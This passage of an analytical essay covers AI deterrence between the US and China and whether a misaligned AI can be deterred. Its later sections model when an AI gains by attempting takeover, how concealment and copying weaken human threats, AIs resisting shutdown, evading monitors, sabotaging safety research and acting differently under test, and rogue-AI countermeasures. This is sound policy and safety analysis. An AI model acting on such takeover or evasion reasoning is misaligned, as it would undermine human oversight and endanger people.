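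Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They point out that MAIM includes inspections and discussions meant to improve matters.

### Would MAIM make war more likely?

Rehman and colleagues predicted that the two sides would watch each other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes a spiral much like Schelling's reciprocal fear, with data centres in place of bombers.

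Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND complaint that threats of sabotage are coercive by arguing that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that disrupting it is self-defence. They expect international norms to change once governments understand the danger. Wildeford and Delaney observe that countries currently regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unthinkable. The self-defence argument would be more persuasive if governments could agree on what counted as a bid for dominance, but each would probably see its own project as defensive and its rival's as a grab for power.

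The fairest comparison is between MAIM and a race in which rivals are just as suspicious of each other but have no agreed escalation ladder, inspections or discussions. MAIM could well be safer than such a race. But much of the improvement would come from the inspections and discussions, which governments could try without endorsing sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument for combining them with the threat of sabotage is that rivals are unlikely to accept limits on AI without some way to stop violations. This is a serious argument because neither the United States nor China would trust the other's word alone.

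MAIM also works less well with countries that have no leading AI project of their own. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that Russia might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI. An American threat to sabotage Russian AI would hardly restrain Russia, because it would have little AI to sabotage.

### Delaney's odds

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney breaks MAIM into three claims and estimates how likely each is. Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, assumes the United States is in the lead. He sees a 70 percent chance that Chinese leaders would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to end either their rule or their country's standing as a great power. If they did, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would set American AI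 back by six months or more. Given such attacks, he sees a 60 percent chance that Washington would give way. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold.

The estimate of Chinese fears may be too high. China's nuclear weapons would probably still protect it from conquest, and Delaney himself notes that influential Chinese are more doubtful than Americans that today's approach to AI will produce superintelligence. They might also expect to catch up by stealing the American models.

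The claim that China would attack seems the weakest. Both superpowers held back from attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, even though China's ability to retaliate against them was far weaker than the United States' ability to retaliate against China is now. But Delaney counts cyberattacks and anonymous sabotage as attacks, and these are much easier for a leader to approve than an air raid.

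No one knows whether Washington would give way. Delaney expects American voters to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China could make a settlement easier by slowing its own work. But a president who accepted a settlement would face accusations of yielding to blackmail.

Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months, but his second claim already includes a delay of that length. On his own figures, the chance of the delay is therefore 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, whether or not Washington gives way. The estimate also leaves out successful deterrence. If the threat of sabotage worked perfectly, China would not need to attack, and the second claim would be false.

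Delaney is right to separate MAIM as a forecast from MAIM as a recommendation, since it might describe what states will do and still be a bad policy. The practical advice depends on which future someone prefers. A supporter of MAIM would leave data centres somewhat exposed to foreign sabotage, while a supporter of an American race would fortify them.

### Reckless projects and misaligned AI

MAIM gives governments a reason to care how safely their rivals work. In a recursion, AI would design new systems with little human oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja note that this would alarm even a country's allies, because a loss of control would threaten them too. If the threat of sabotage pushed developers towards slower methods that people could supervise, it would reduce both the danger from the AI and the danger of one country dominating the others.

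But the threat of sabotage might also make a reckless project worse. A government that expected an attack would want to finish first. It might skip safety tests that took months, or keep the project so secret that outside experts couldn't point out its faults. Data centres that governments had left open to foreign sabotage might be easier for criminals to steal from.

MAIM deters governments and companies, not the AI. The threat of sabotage matters to officials who want the project to succeed. Sabotage might stop a misaligned AI that had not yet spread, but only by disabling it, and someone would have to notice the danger in time. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced AI systems can often tell when people are testing them, and sometimes change their behavior as a result. Developers who can examine their own system every day may therefore misjudge its goals, and a foreign intelligence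 service would be even more likely to.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests making the future AI part of the arrangement through a public agreement that any country breaking an AI treaty should lose more than it gained by cheating. A superintelligence built by cheating would then know what people had wanted done about it. This would avoid MAIM's problem of having to catch the project in time, but it assumes the superintelligence would care what people agreed, and a misaligned one could ignore the agreement.

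### Has any government adopted it?

No government appears to have adopted MAIM as policy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, has urged policymakers to put *Superintelligence Strategy* into action. In early 2026, Mazarr wrote that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he sees a race to be won rather than mutual vulnerability.

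This counts against the claim that MAIM already describes the world. MIRI asked in its 2025 essay why states were not yet threatening or sabotaging each other's AI, apart from restricting exports. Supporters of MAIM could answer that nobody has made an all-out bid for superintelligence, so there has been nothing to sabotage. That may be true, but a threat can deter only people who know about it. If Mazarr is right about how the two governments think, something other than MAIM is restraining them.

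RAND's own later proposals would reduce the threat of sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry more resilient. The more resilient either country makes its AI industry, the less its rivals will be able to threaten its data centres, and the harder MAIM will be to establish.

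## What could make the rivalry more stable?

The United States and the Soviet Union never came to trust each other, but after the early 1960s they had fewer crises that could have ended in nuclear war. Three things that helped have possible counterparts for AGI: nuclear forces that could survive an attack, a direct line between the two capitals, and arms limits that each side could check for itself.

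Submarines and hardened silos made a surprise nuclear attack pointless, because the victim could still retaliate. It is less obvious what would have to survive in an AGI race. One answer is each country's AI industry, because a rival would then gain little by bombing data centres. Another is the independence of a country that has lost the race. Its nuclear submarines already protect that, if deterrence still works after AGI.

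During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a teletype link, and they used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The equivalent for AI would be a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the United States and China have now agreed to create.

In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an agreement that froze the number of missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences so that each side could still count on its ability to retaliate. Satellites could photograph silos, so neither government had to admit inspectors. But the freeze didn't cover warheads, and both superpowers went on to fit more of them to each missile. An AGI agreement could have the same fault if it limited chips, which are fairly easy to count,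 but not the algorithms that run on them.

### Making defeat survivable

In nuclear planning, commanders whose forces can ride out an attack don't have to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea in their AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026. They think an all-out race is itself a serious danger to the United States. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

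The two parts of the strategy affect different terms in the preventive-strike calculation. In the earlier example, a strike with a 50 percent chance of success was worthwhile once the chance of a rival's dominance passed 40 percent. If more resilient American data centres cut a Chinese strike's chance of success to 20 percent, China would never gain by striking. If better defences also halved what the United States would lose under Chinese dominance, the threshold for an American strike on China would rise from 40 to 80 percent.

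However, none of this makes China less afraid of losing the race. Its leaders could no longer hope to stop an American project by force, so they might race harder. The strategy would therefore work best if China could also survive losing, and American officials would have to accept that this is good for the United States.

Some defences could also make the rivalry less stable. A network of sensors and interceptors built to stop AI-guided missiles might also stop some of China's nuclear retaliation, and Kent and Thaler found that nationwide missile defences generally eroded stability. Spare electrical transformers, secure software and vaccine stocks would protect Americans without threatening anyone's deterrent. They would also go out of date more slowly than a defence against one particular weapon, which matters if AI starts to improve faster than governments can buy equipment.

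In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr recommends a similar approach called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI programmes and on accidents and misuse, and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. The main element is resilience across society, including dispersed data centres and practice at running essential services when some of their systems have failed.

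Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. His case depends more on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country suddenly gains total dominance. Neither side would then have much reason for a preventive attack, and resilience would be most useful against terrorists, criminals and accidents. But if the forecast is wrong, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep just when it mattered most. Chinese officials might also feel threatened by two of his other measures, interpreting heavy American investment as racing and closer surveillance as preparation for sabotage.

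### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts ways of preventing an attack on an AI project into three approaches: "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond", and "reassure and reward".

A government that relies on protection can shoot down missiles, hide or harden its data centres, or spread the work among several sites and allied countries. It pays most of the cost in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and tight security slows the research. An attacker can still look for whatever remains exposed. Protection also does little to deter cheap sabotage, which can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Mueller counts destroying a rival's weapons before it can use them as a form of protection, but doing this could start the war that protection was supposed to prevent.

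Threats of retaliation can look cheaper, because the United States already pays for armed forces that could punish China. But they have to be believable, and few people would believe that a president would start a major war over a corrupted training run. A clear red line makes a threat more credible, but it also shows the rival how far it can safely go. Threats also do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay anonymous.

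Reassurance means trying to make peace more attractive than attacking. Mueller points to Japan in 1941, when leaders who felt strategically desperate launched a disastrous war. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AGI race might feel similarly desperate. The United States could offer joint research, more openness about its projects, or a multinational effort in which allies restrained it. It could even deliberately leave its data centres exposed, although that would be hard to arrange because the industry is large and privately owned.

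Reassurance is difficult because reputations change slowly and governments can break promises. Mueller thinks rewards work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behavior. By that standard, regular access to American AI would reassure China more than a US promise to be generous after winning.

The approaches also conflict with each other. A country can't make its data centres as safe as possible while leaving them vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, and sharing technology may calm a rival while making it more capable of attacking. Mueller therefore favours measures that help with one approach without undermining the others. The ability to trace covert attacks is a good example, since it makes threats more credible without giving anyone a new weapon. Spare capacity is another, but companies may not want to pay for it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires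 Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a competitive national AI strategy. Companies may find that argument more persuasive than one based on international stability.

### Can anyone verify a limit on AI?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology falls into this zone when its military and civilian forms are hard to tell apart and it is deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

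Nuclear technology has only the first problem. A centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but it sits in a specialised plant where an inspector learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. AI has both. The same system might plan deliveries for a shop or attacks for a swarm of drones. To find out which, an inspector might need to see its code, training data and how its owner uses it, which could expose military weaknesses and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that states will refuse such inspections even when both sides would benefit from a limit.

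One proposal is to keep military AI recognisable instead of trying to limit AI itself. Rockets offer a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them, while the space launchers stayed above ground. This also made the missiles easier to identify.

Vaynman and Volpe want an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to create such differences deliberately. Military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on separate chips and networks, and keep records of their reasoning that auditors could follow. Members would share advanced military AI only with countries that followed the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches conditions to nuclear exports. Companies would have commercial reasons to join. The American chemical industry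 took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion from regulated markets might have cost it $600 million a year.

A state that wanted to hide a weapon could leave off the watermark, so the cartel would still need a way to find unmarked systems. Vaynman and Volpe accept that their plan works only if cheating brings a small, brief advantage and being first to AGI does not let a state eliminate its adversaries. Many people who fear an AGI race expect the opposite. The plan also leaves civilian AI largely unrestricted, although a private company may well build the first AGI.

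Miles Brundage is more hopeful about verification because the most capable AI systems need enormous numbers of specialised chips. Vaynman and Volpe think AI lacks the choke points that make some technologies controllable, citing DeepSeek's success despite American export restrictions. Brundage sees a choke point in the chip industry, where a few companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, dominate production. If inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the owners to account for their use. Brundage aims to reduce "dark compute", computing power that nobody has accounted for, to an acceptable level.

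In a hypothetical example, a country has a million chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and a treaty bans training runs of more than 10^27 operations. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of the chips, the remaining 50,000 can perform 5 × 10^19 operations a second. They would need about 230 days to complete a run at the limit, which gives inspectors some time to find them. But if better algorithms then cut the computation needed for the same capability by a factor of ten, the hidden chips could produce an equally capable system in 23 days, with a run well below the treaty's limit.

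Brundage acknowledges that algorithms matter, that companies can hide who controls a data centre, and that nobody can tell from outside what its chips are doing. He hopes special hardware could confirm that a system follows certain rules without revealing anything else about it. Such hardware would answer much of Vaynman and Volpe's objection, since inspections would expose fewer secrets. He wants governments to speed up this research now, because past arms control agreements took years to negotiate and carry out.

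The disagreement is partly about what to limit. Inspectors cannot tell by counting chips whether an AI is helping to aim missiles, so Vaynman and Volpe are probably right that limits on military uses would be very hard to verify. For AGI, a limit on the largest training runs, or a requirement to test the systems they produce, would matter more. Brundage has the better argument about those measures, at least while the leading systems need far more computing power than anything else. Governments would need to revise the limit regularly as algorithms improved, and verification would become harder if China built a separate chip industry.

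### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed mainly to talk. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails earlier in 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue by late September, even though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

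After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a continuing dialogue, with another meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed the same plans but kept the term AI.

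Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. This vagueness would have mattered less in 1963, when both governments knew roughly what a nuclear emergency would look like. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory, officials would have to decide whether to tell China that an American company had lost control, probably before they understood what had happened. In the Robot Insurgency games that Smith and colleagues ran, the United States needed Chinese help within days if a rogue AI was responsible, so it could do serious harm if officials stayed silent for a week out of embarrassment.

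A hotline is useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. It would help if they agreed in advance on events that always require a message, such as an AI copying itself out of a laboratory. Officials would then have less to argue about in an emergency, and the other side would be less likely to see a warning as a confession or a trick.

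Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but didn't settle on a definition. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

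Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work. It would be difficult to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell an officer who weighs an AI's advice from one who approves whatever appears on the screen. The two leaders also disagree about formal rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes Trump's opposition to global regulation, and his administration tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The two countries' cooperation so far resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow more than the arms control treaties of 1972.

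### Proposals to pace development

Some of the most specific proposals for slowing down have come from AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal developers would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

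Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

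Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Much the same happened after SALT, when the superpowers kept to their launcher limits but added warheads. A fixed wait avoids this problem, although someone still has to decide which models count as much stronger.

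The bigger difficulty is that an American law would not bind China. If each generation of AI takes six months to build and the United States is six months ahead, a 90-day wait stretches each American generation to about nine months. A rival still taking six months would catch up after two generations. The United States could therefore wait a few times on its own, but a lasting slowdown would need China to slow down too, and some way to check that it had. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) also reports a domestic objection from David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, who dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to control. Leading companies can profit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but that doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary.

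### Would stability make AI safer?

Governments that feel secure have less reason to cut corners. In the race model by Abraham and colleagues, raising the value of second place from 20 to 60 reduces the gain from racing alone from 16 to 8, which is less than the shared danger of 10. Each country would still need some confidence that the other would be cautious, but resilience could make caution possible even if they haven't agreed on how dangerous AI is.

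Stability alone does not make countries stop building. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing after the treaties of 1972 until it peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. The extra warheads were expensive and increased the risk of accidents, but they had no goals of their own. Each new generation of AI might escape human control, so two countries that did not fear attack from each other could still build their way to a disaster. Frelinger and Mueller do not claim that stability would prevent this, since their strategy does not try to change the pace of development.

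Predd and colleagues argue that stability matters mainly because it makes room for other safeguards. If so, its effect on misalignment depends on how developers use the extra time. The risk falls if companies use it for testing and for research into controlling AI, but may stay the same or rise if they use it to train larger systems. Amodei's waiting period and a well-designed incident channel would reduce the danger from AI more directly than a promise not to bomb data centres.

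Some measures that protect an AI project from a rival could make a misaligned AI harder to stop. Hidden, dispersed and duplicated data centres are difficult for a foreign air force to destroy, but their owners may also struggle to shut them down if an AI has gained control of the network connecting them. Other kinds of resilience, such as secure power grids and hospitals that can work offline, help against both hostile states and runaway AI, so governments have good reason to fund those first. Before helping companies disperse their data centres, governments could require regular drills in which each company shows that it can find and switch off every copy of its most capable system.

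## Can a misaligned AI be deterred?

Nuclear threats deter governments because governments want to keep their cities and know an enemy can destroy them. A misaligned AI might have nothing comparable to lose, and the people threatening it might not know where all its copies are. But its developers can retrain it and control much of what it sees, which no American president could do to the Soviet Union.

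### What a threat requires

Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that coercion depends on knowing "what an adversary treasures and what scares him". The adversary must also understand which behavior will bring harm and which will avoid it. Every deterrent threat therefore includes a promise to withhold the harm if the adversary complies. Someone facing a gunman who says "one more step and I shoot" has a reason to stop only if stopping will keep the gunman from firing.

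A threat works only on a target that has something to lose, believes the threat, can't hide from whoever makes it, and would be better off complying. The Soviet government met all these conditions fairly well.

An AI's goals may be much less familiar than those of Soviet leaders, but people might still find a threat that deters it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) points out that an AI can't achieve its goals after someone has shut it down or replaced those goals with others. Most AIs that pursue goals would therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if they felt no fear. One exception would be an AI that only wanted something to happen tomorrow, since it would lose nothing if its developers deleted it the day after.

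Copying an AI weakens the threat of deleting it. If a thousand copies share a goal, losing one barely matters to the rest. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by the research organisation Forethought for paying AIs to cooperate, also considers copies that care only about what they receive themselves. Such copies would be easier to threaten, but people would have to find and threaten each one.

The editors of the essays by Kreps and colleagues call deterrence "a psychological phenomenon", so deterring an AI depends on what it believes. Soviet leaders could check what Americans told them with their own spies and satellites. An AI mostly has to rely on what people show it, and developers often invent scenarios to test how it behaves. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes this as a "very vulnerable epistemic position". Redwood, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, is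 mainly concerned that AIs won't believe genuine promises. But an AI that has been through hundreds of fake emergencies may not believe a genuine threat either.

Finding the AI behind an attack could be harder than tracing a missile. Vox notes that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and that a rogue AI could quickly copy itself across any servers it had access to. It might also hide that anything had happened. If a laboratory uses AI to monitor its other AIs, the misaligned one could be among the monitors, as if Soviet officers had been running the American radar stations.

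Schelling argued that a threat deters only if it carries an implied promise to spare a target that complies. This may be the hardest condition to meet with a misaligned AI, because a company that discovers the misalignment will normally retrain or replace the system. An AI that expects this to happen eventually, whatever it does, has no reason to comply when threatened with shutdown.

### The takeover calculation

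Suppose an AI would gain 100 from a successful takeover, 30 from complying and 0 from a failed attempt. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 100*p* on average, so it complies only while *p* is below 30 percent.

Now suppose that people can punish a failed attempt with a loss of 50. An attempt is then worth 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*), and the AI complies until *p* reaches about 53 percent. If *G* is the gain from takeover, *C* the value of complying and *H* the harm from punishment, the threshold is:

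*p* = (*C* + *H*)/(*G* + *H*)

If the AI doesn't care about the punishment, *H* is zero and the threshold goes back to 30 percent. If it expects its developers to delete it even when it behaves, *C* is zero too, and any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

Concealment also lowers the threshold. Suppose people miss 60 percent of failed attempts, and the AI then keeps the 30 it would have had by complying. Its average payoff from a failed attempt is now −2 (0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 50 = −2), and the threshold drops from 53 to about 31 percent. Doubling the punishment would raise it to 43 percent. Doubling the share of failed attempts that people notice would raise it to 48 percent, so in this example better monitoring deters the AI more than a harsher threat.

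Deterrence gets harder as the AI becomes more capable. The table shows what people would need to offer or threaten to keep it compliant, assuming they notice every failed attempt.

| AI's chance of success | Punishment needed if complying is worth 30 | Value of complying needed without punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 17 | 40 |
| 60 percent | 75 | 60 |
| 90 percent | 600 | 90 |
| 99 percent | 6,900 | 99 |

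A punishment of 600, let alone 6,900, may be impossible, because deleting an AI can take away only what it would otherwise have had. Rewards don't have to grow as fast, but by the last row people would have to give the AI nearly everything it could have taken. A superpower that feared for its deterrent could build more submarines, but people facing an AI might have to strengthen their position every few months, each time a better model appeared.

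### A game between humans and AGI

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, treat humans and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, as well as anything more violent. Their model gives these payoffs, with the AIs' first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
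| AIs ignore humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000, when each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein think current law makes this outcome more likely. An AI is its developer's property, and the police and courts would support a company that wanted to delete it. The company benefits from replacing a faulty model, but everyone shares the risk that the model will fight back.

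Fines and criminal penalties wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects destruction has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be deleted might work better. In one version of the game, humans still exploit the AIs but treat them less harshly, with payoffs of 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for humans. The AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting, which would give them 1,000. But this depends on generous assumptions. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, there isn't enough to give the AIs the 1,000 they would get from fighting and humans the 3,000 they would get from leaving the AIs alone. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that people would keep honouring a right that reduced their own payoff so much.

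Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations already can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. War would end such trade, so both sides would have something to lose. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack.

The figure of 1,667 ignores discounting, the preference for getting things sooner. If the discount is steep enough, no number of trades can make trading better than attacking, though Salib and Goldstein write that including discounting would generally just mean more trades. Suppose each trade is worth 0.1 percent less to the AI than the one before. Even an endless series is then worth only 3/0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the AI would gain by attacking. For trade to win, the discount has to be below 0.06 percent per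 trade, or about 20 percent a year with one trade a day. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within a year would discount the future much more than that, so the right to trade would do little to restrain it unless the law also protected it from replacement.

Cooperation in this model also requires that neither side knows when trading will end. If the AI can foresee a date when it will no longer need people, it has less reason to be peaceful as that date gets closer. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful for a long time, even if AI becomes better than them at everything, because a very capable AI would still gain by leaving less valuable work to humans, as a surgeon who types quickly might still hire a typist. They admit that this fails if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy. Data centres already compete with households for electricity,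 so this exception could be important.

Trade could also make a later war worse. An AI with savings could buy computing power, weapons or political influence, and attack once it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight. They also suggest that people keep some way of destroying things the AI values, perhaps an automatic system that could cripple the production of advanced chips. They compare this to a secure second strike. This threat is better than most because losing the newest chips would probably hurt an AI much more than people. But an automatic system could go off by mistake, and an AI that planned ahead could stockpile chips.

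Even if trade worked as well as Salib and Goldstein hope, mutual attack would remain an equilibrium. Each side would still want to strike first if it expected the other to, as in Schelling's story of the burglar. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights would help here too, as a costly signal that people intended to cooperate.

### Why a bargain might fail

James Fearon, who doubts that AGI would end nuclear deterrence, asked in 1995 why rational states go to war. War destroys resources, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war between humans and AIs that would destroy 20 percent of all resources. If each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80 percent, each expects 40 percent from fighting, and they can bargain over the 20 percent that peace would save. If the AIs' chance of winning rises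 to 90 percent, they expect 72 percent and humans expect 8, so a settlement, though still possible, would be terrible for humans.

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) reviews Fearon's explanations for why such settlements fail. The two sides may be unable to commit to the terms. They may have private information about their strength and a reason to lie about it. Or they may be fighting over something they can't divide, although Clifton considers this the least plausible explanation, since the two sides could agree to a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning a conflict.

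AI might make commitment easier if each side could inspect the other's workings. At present, people can't reliably read an AI's intentions, and an AI can't read a company's. Clifton also warns that some AI systems may follow a messy set of rules of thumb instead of behaving like rational agents. This is a problem for every calculation about deterrence, because such an AI might give in to a threat it should have ignored, or carry on despite one that should have stopped it.

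### Paying weaker AIs to help

People could offer a misaligned AI less if they made the bargain early. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes approaching misaligned AIs while they have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. In the takeover calculation, complying has to be worth only slightly more than 1 to such an AI. The AI can also expect a more capable model, probably with different goals, to replace it soon, so it shares people's interest in preventing its successor from taking over.

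The AI could reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, or report security holes it had found. In return, the company would donate to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests, since the AI couldn't enforce a contract itself. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word.

Forethought wants developers to train AIs to accept small payments. An AI that cares about resources in proportion to their amount, and that sees a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, won't settle for less than half of it. Forethought would try to give AIs a preference like this one instead, where *w* is wealth in dollars:

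*u* = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

Having nothing is worth 0 to this AI, having $394 is worth about 0.98, and owning the universe is worth 1. Suppose it thinks that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and that people are 51 percent likely to pay what they promise. Rebelling is then worth 0.5 and an offer of $394 is worth just over 0.5, so the AI accepts the offer. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $394 is equivalent to paying about 10 cents a day indefinitely. Forethought would pay much more than that for safety. A much less cautious AI, whose *u* rises 10,000 times more slowly, would still be affordable at about $1,000 a day.

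But if the AI thought a rebellion was 60 percent likely to succeed, no payment would be enough, because even an infinite one with a 51 percent chance of arriving is worth only 0.51. Forethought accepts that its plan fails with AIs that are nearly certain of winning. The plan also depends on training the AI to be cautious about resources. Forethought argues that this caution is a broad target and easy to reward accurately, which may be right. But developers can train the AI only on small gambles or imaginary large ones, so they might not discover that the caution had failed to carry over to real large ones until the AI had an opportunity to rebel.

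*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is broadly sympathetic to deals but explains how they could fall through. If progress is very fast, AIs may go quickly from being controllable without payment to being too powerful to buy off. A company has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future. The AI may think the offer is another test, or that someone will confiscate its money, since it has no legal standing to object. People, in turn, can't easily tell whether an AI has stopped its secret sabotage.

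These objections apply least to deals that both sides can complete at once. If an AI demonstrates a hidden ability or a trick for evading its monitors, people can check it and pay immediately. Redwood Research notes that some models might offer a deal for no particular reason, without having schemed, so developers would have to pay for evidence rather than confessions. The most practical deals would therefore be those in which developers pay for information about an AI's goals. This is a more modest aim than peace, but the information could give developers a good reason not to build the next model in the same way.

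### Weapons of last resort

If threats and payments failed, people might have to attack an AI that had already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, looked at three ways the United States could do this quickly and without help. The paper leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, but it gives a good idea of what people could credibly threaten.

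One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude. The electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics on the ground, but each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150.

Nobody knows how much equipment the electromagnetic pulses would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the field to a tenth, so the computers in a data centre might survive an attack that ruined the power grid outside. People would then lack the electricity and communications they needed to fight back, while the AI might recover from backups or rely on shielded robots. The attack would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

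The United States could instead try to shut down the internet by interfering with the systems that direct its traffic or by disconnecting cables. This would slow the AI's spread, but the shutdown would probably be incomplete because the internet has many alternative routes and no single owner. It would also severely disrupt essential services. The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. This would do less damage if it worked, but it is speculative, and people might lose control of those programs too.

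Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable and that governments need to plan together before a crisis. The tools also make poor threats. An AI that understood the damage they would do would have good reason to think people wouldn't use them until they were desperate, and by then it might have prepared for them. People could make the threat more believable by making the response automatic, but that would come uncomfortably close to Kahn's Doomsday Machine.

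Threats of smaller measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, are much more believable because carrying them out would do little damage. Vermeer sets these measures aside because they wouldn't stop an AI that had already spread. That limit is a strong reason to watch for the first escaped copy.

### How models behave under threat

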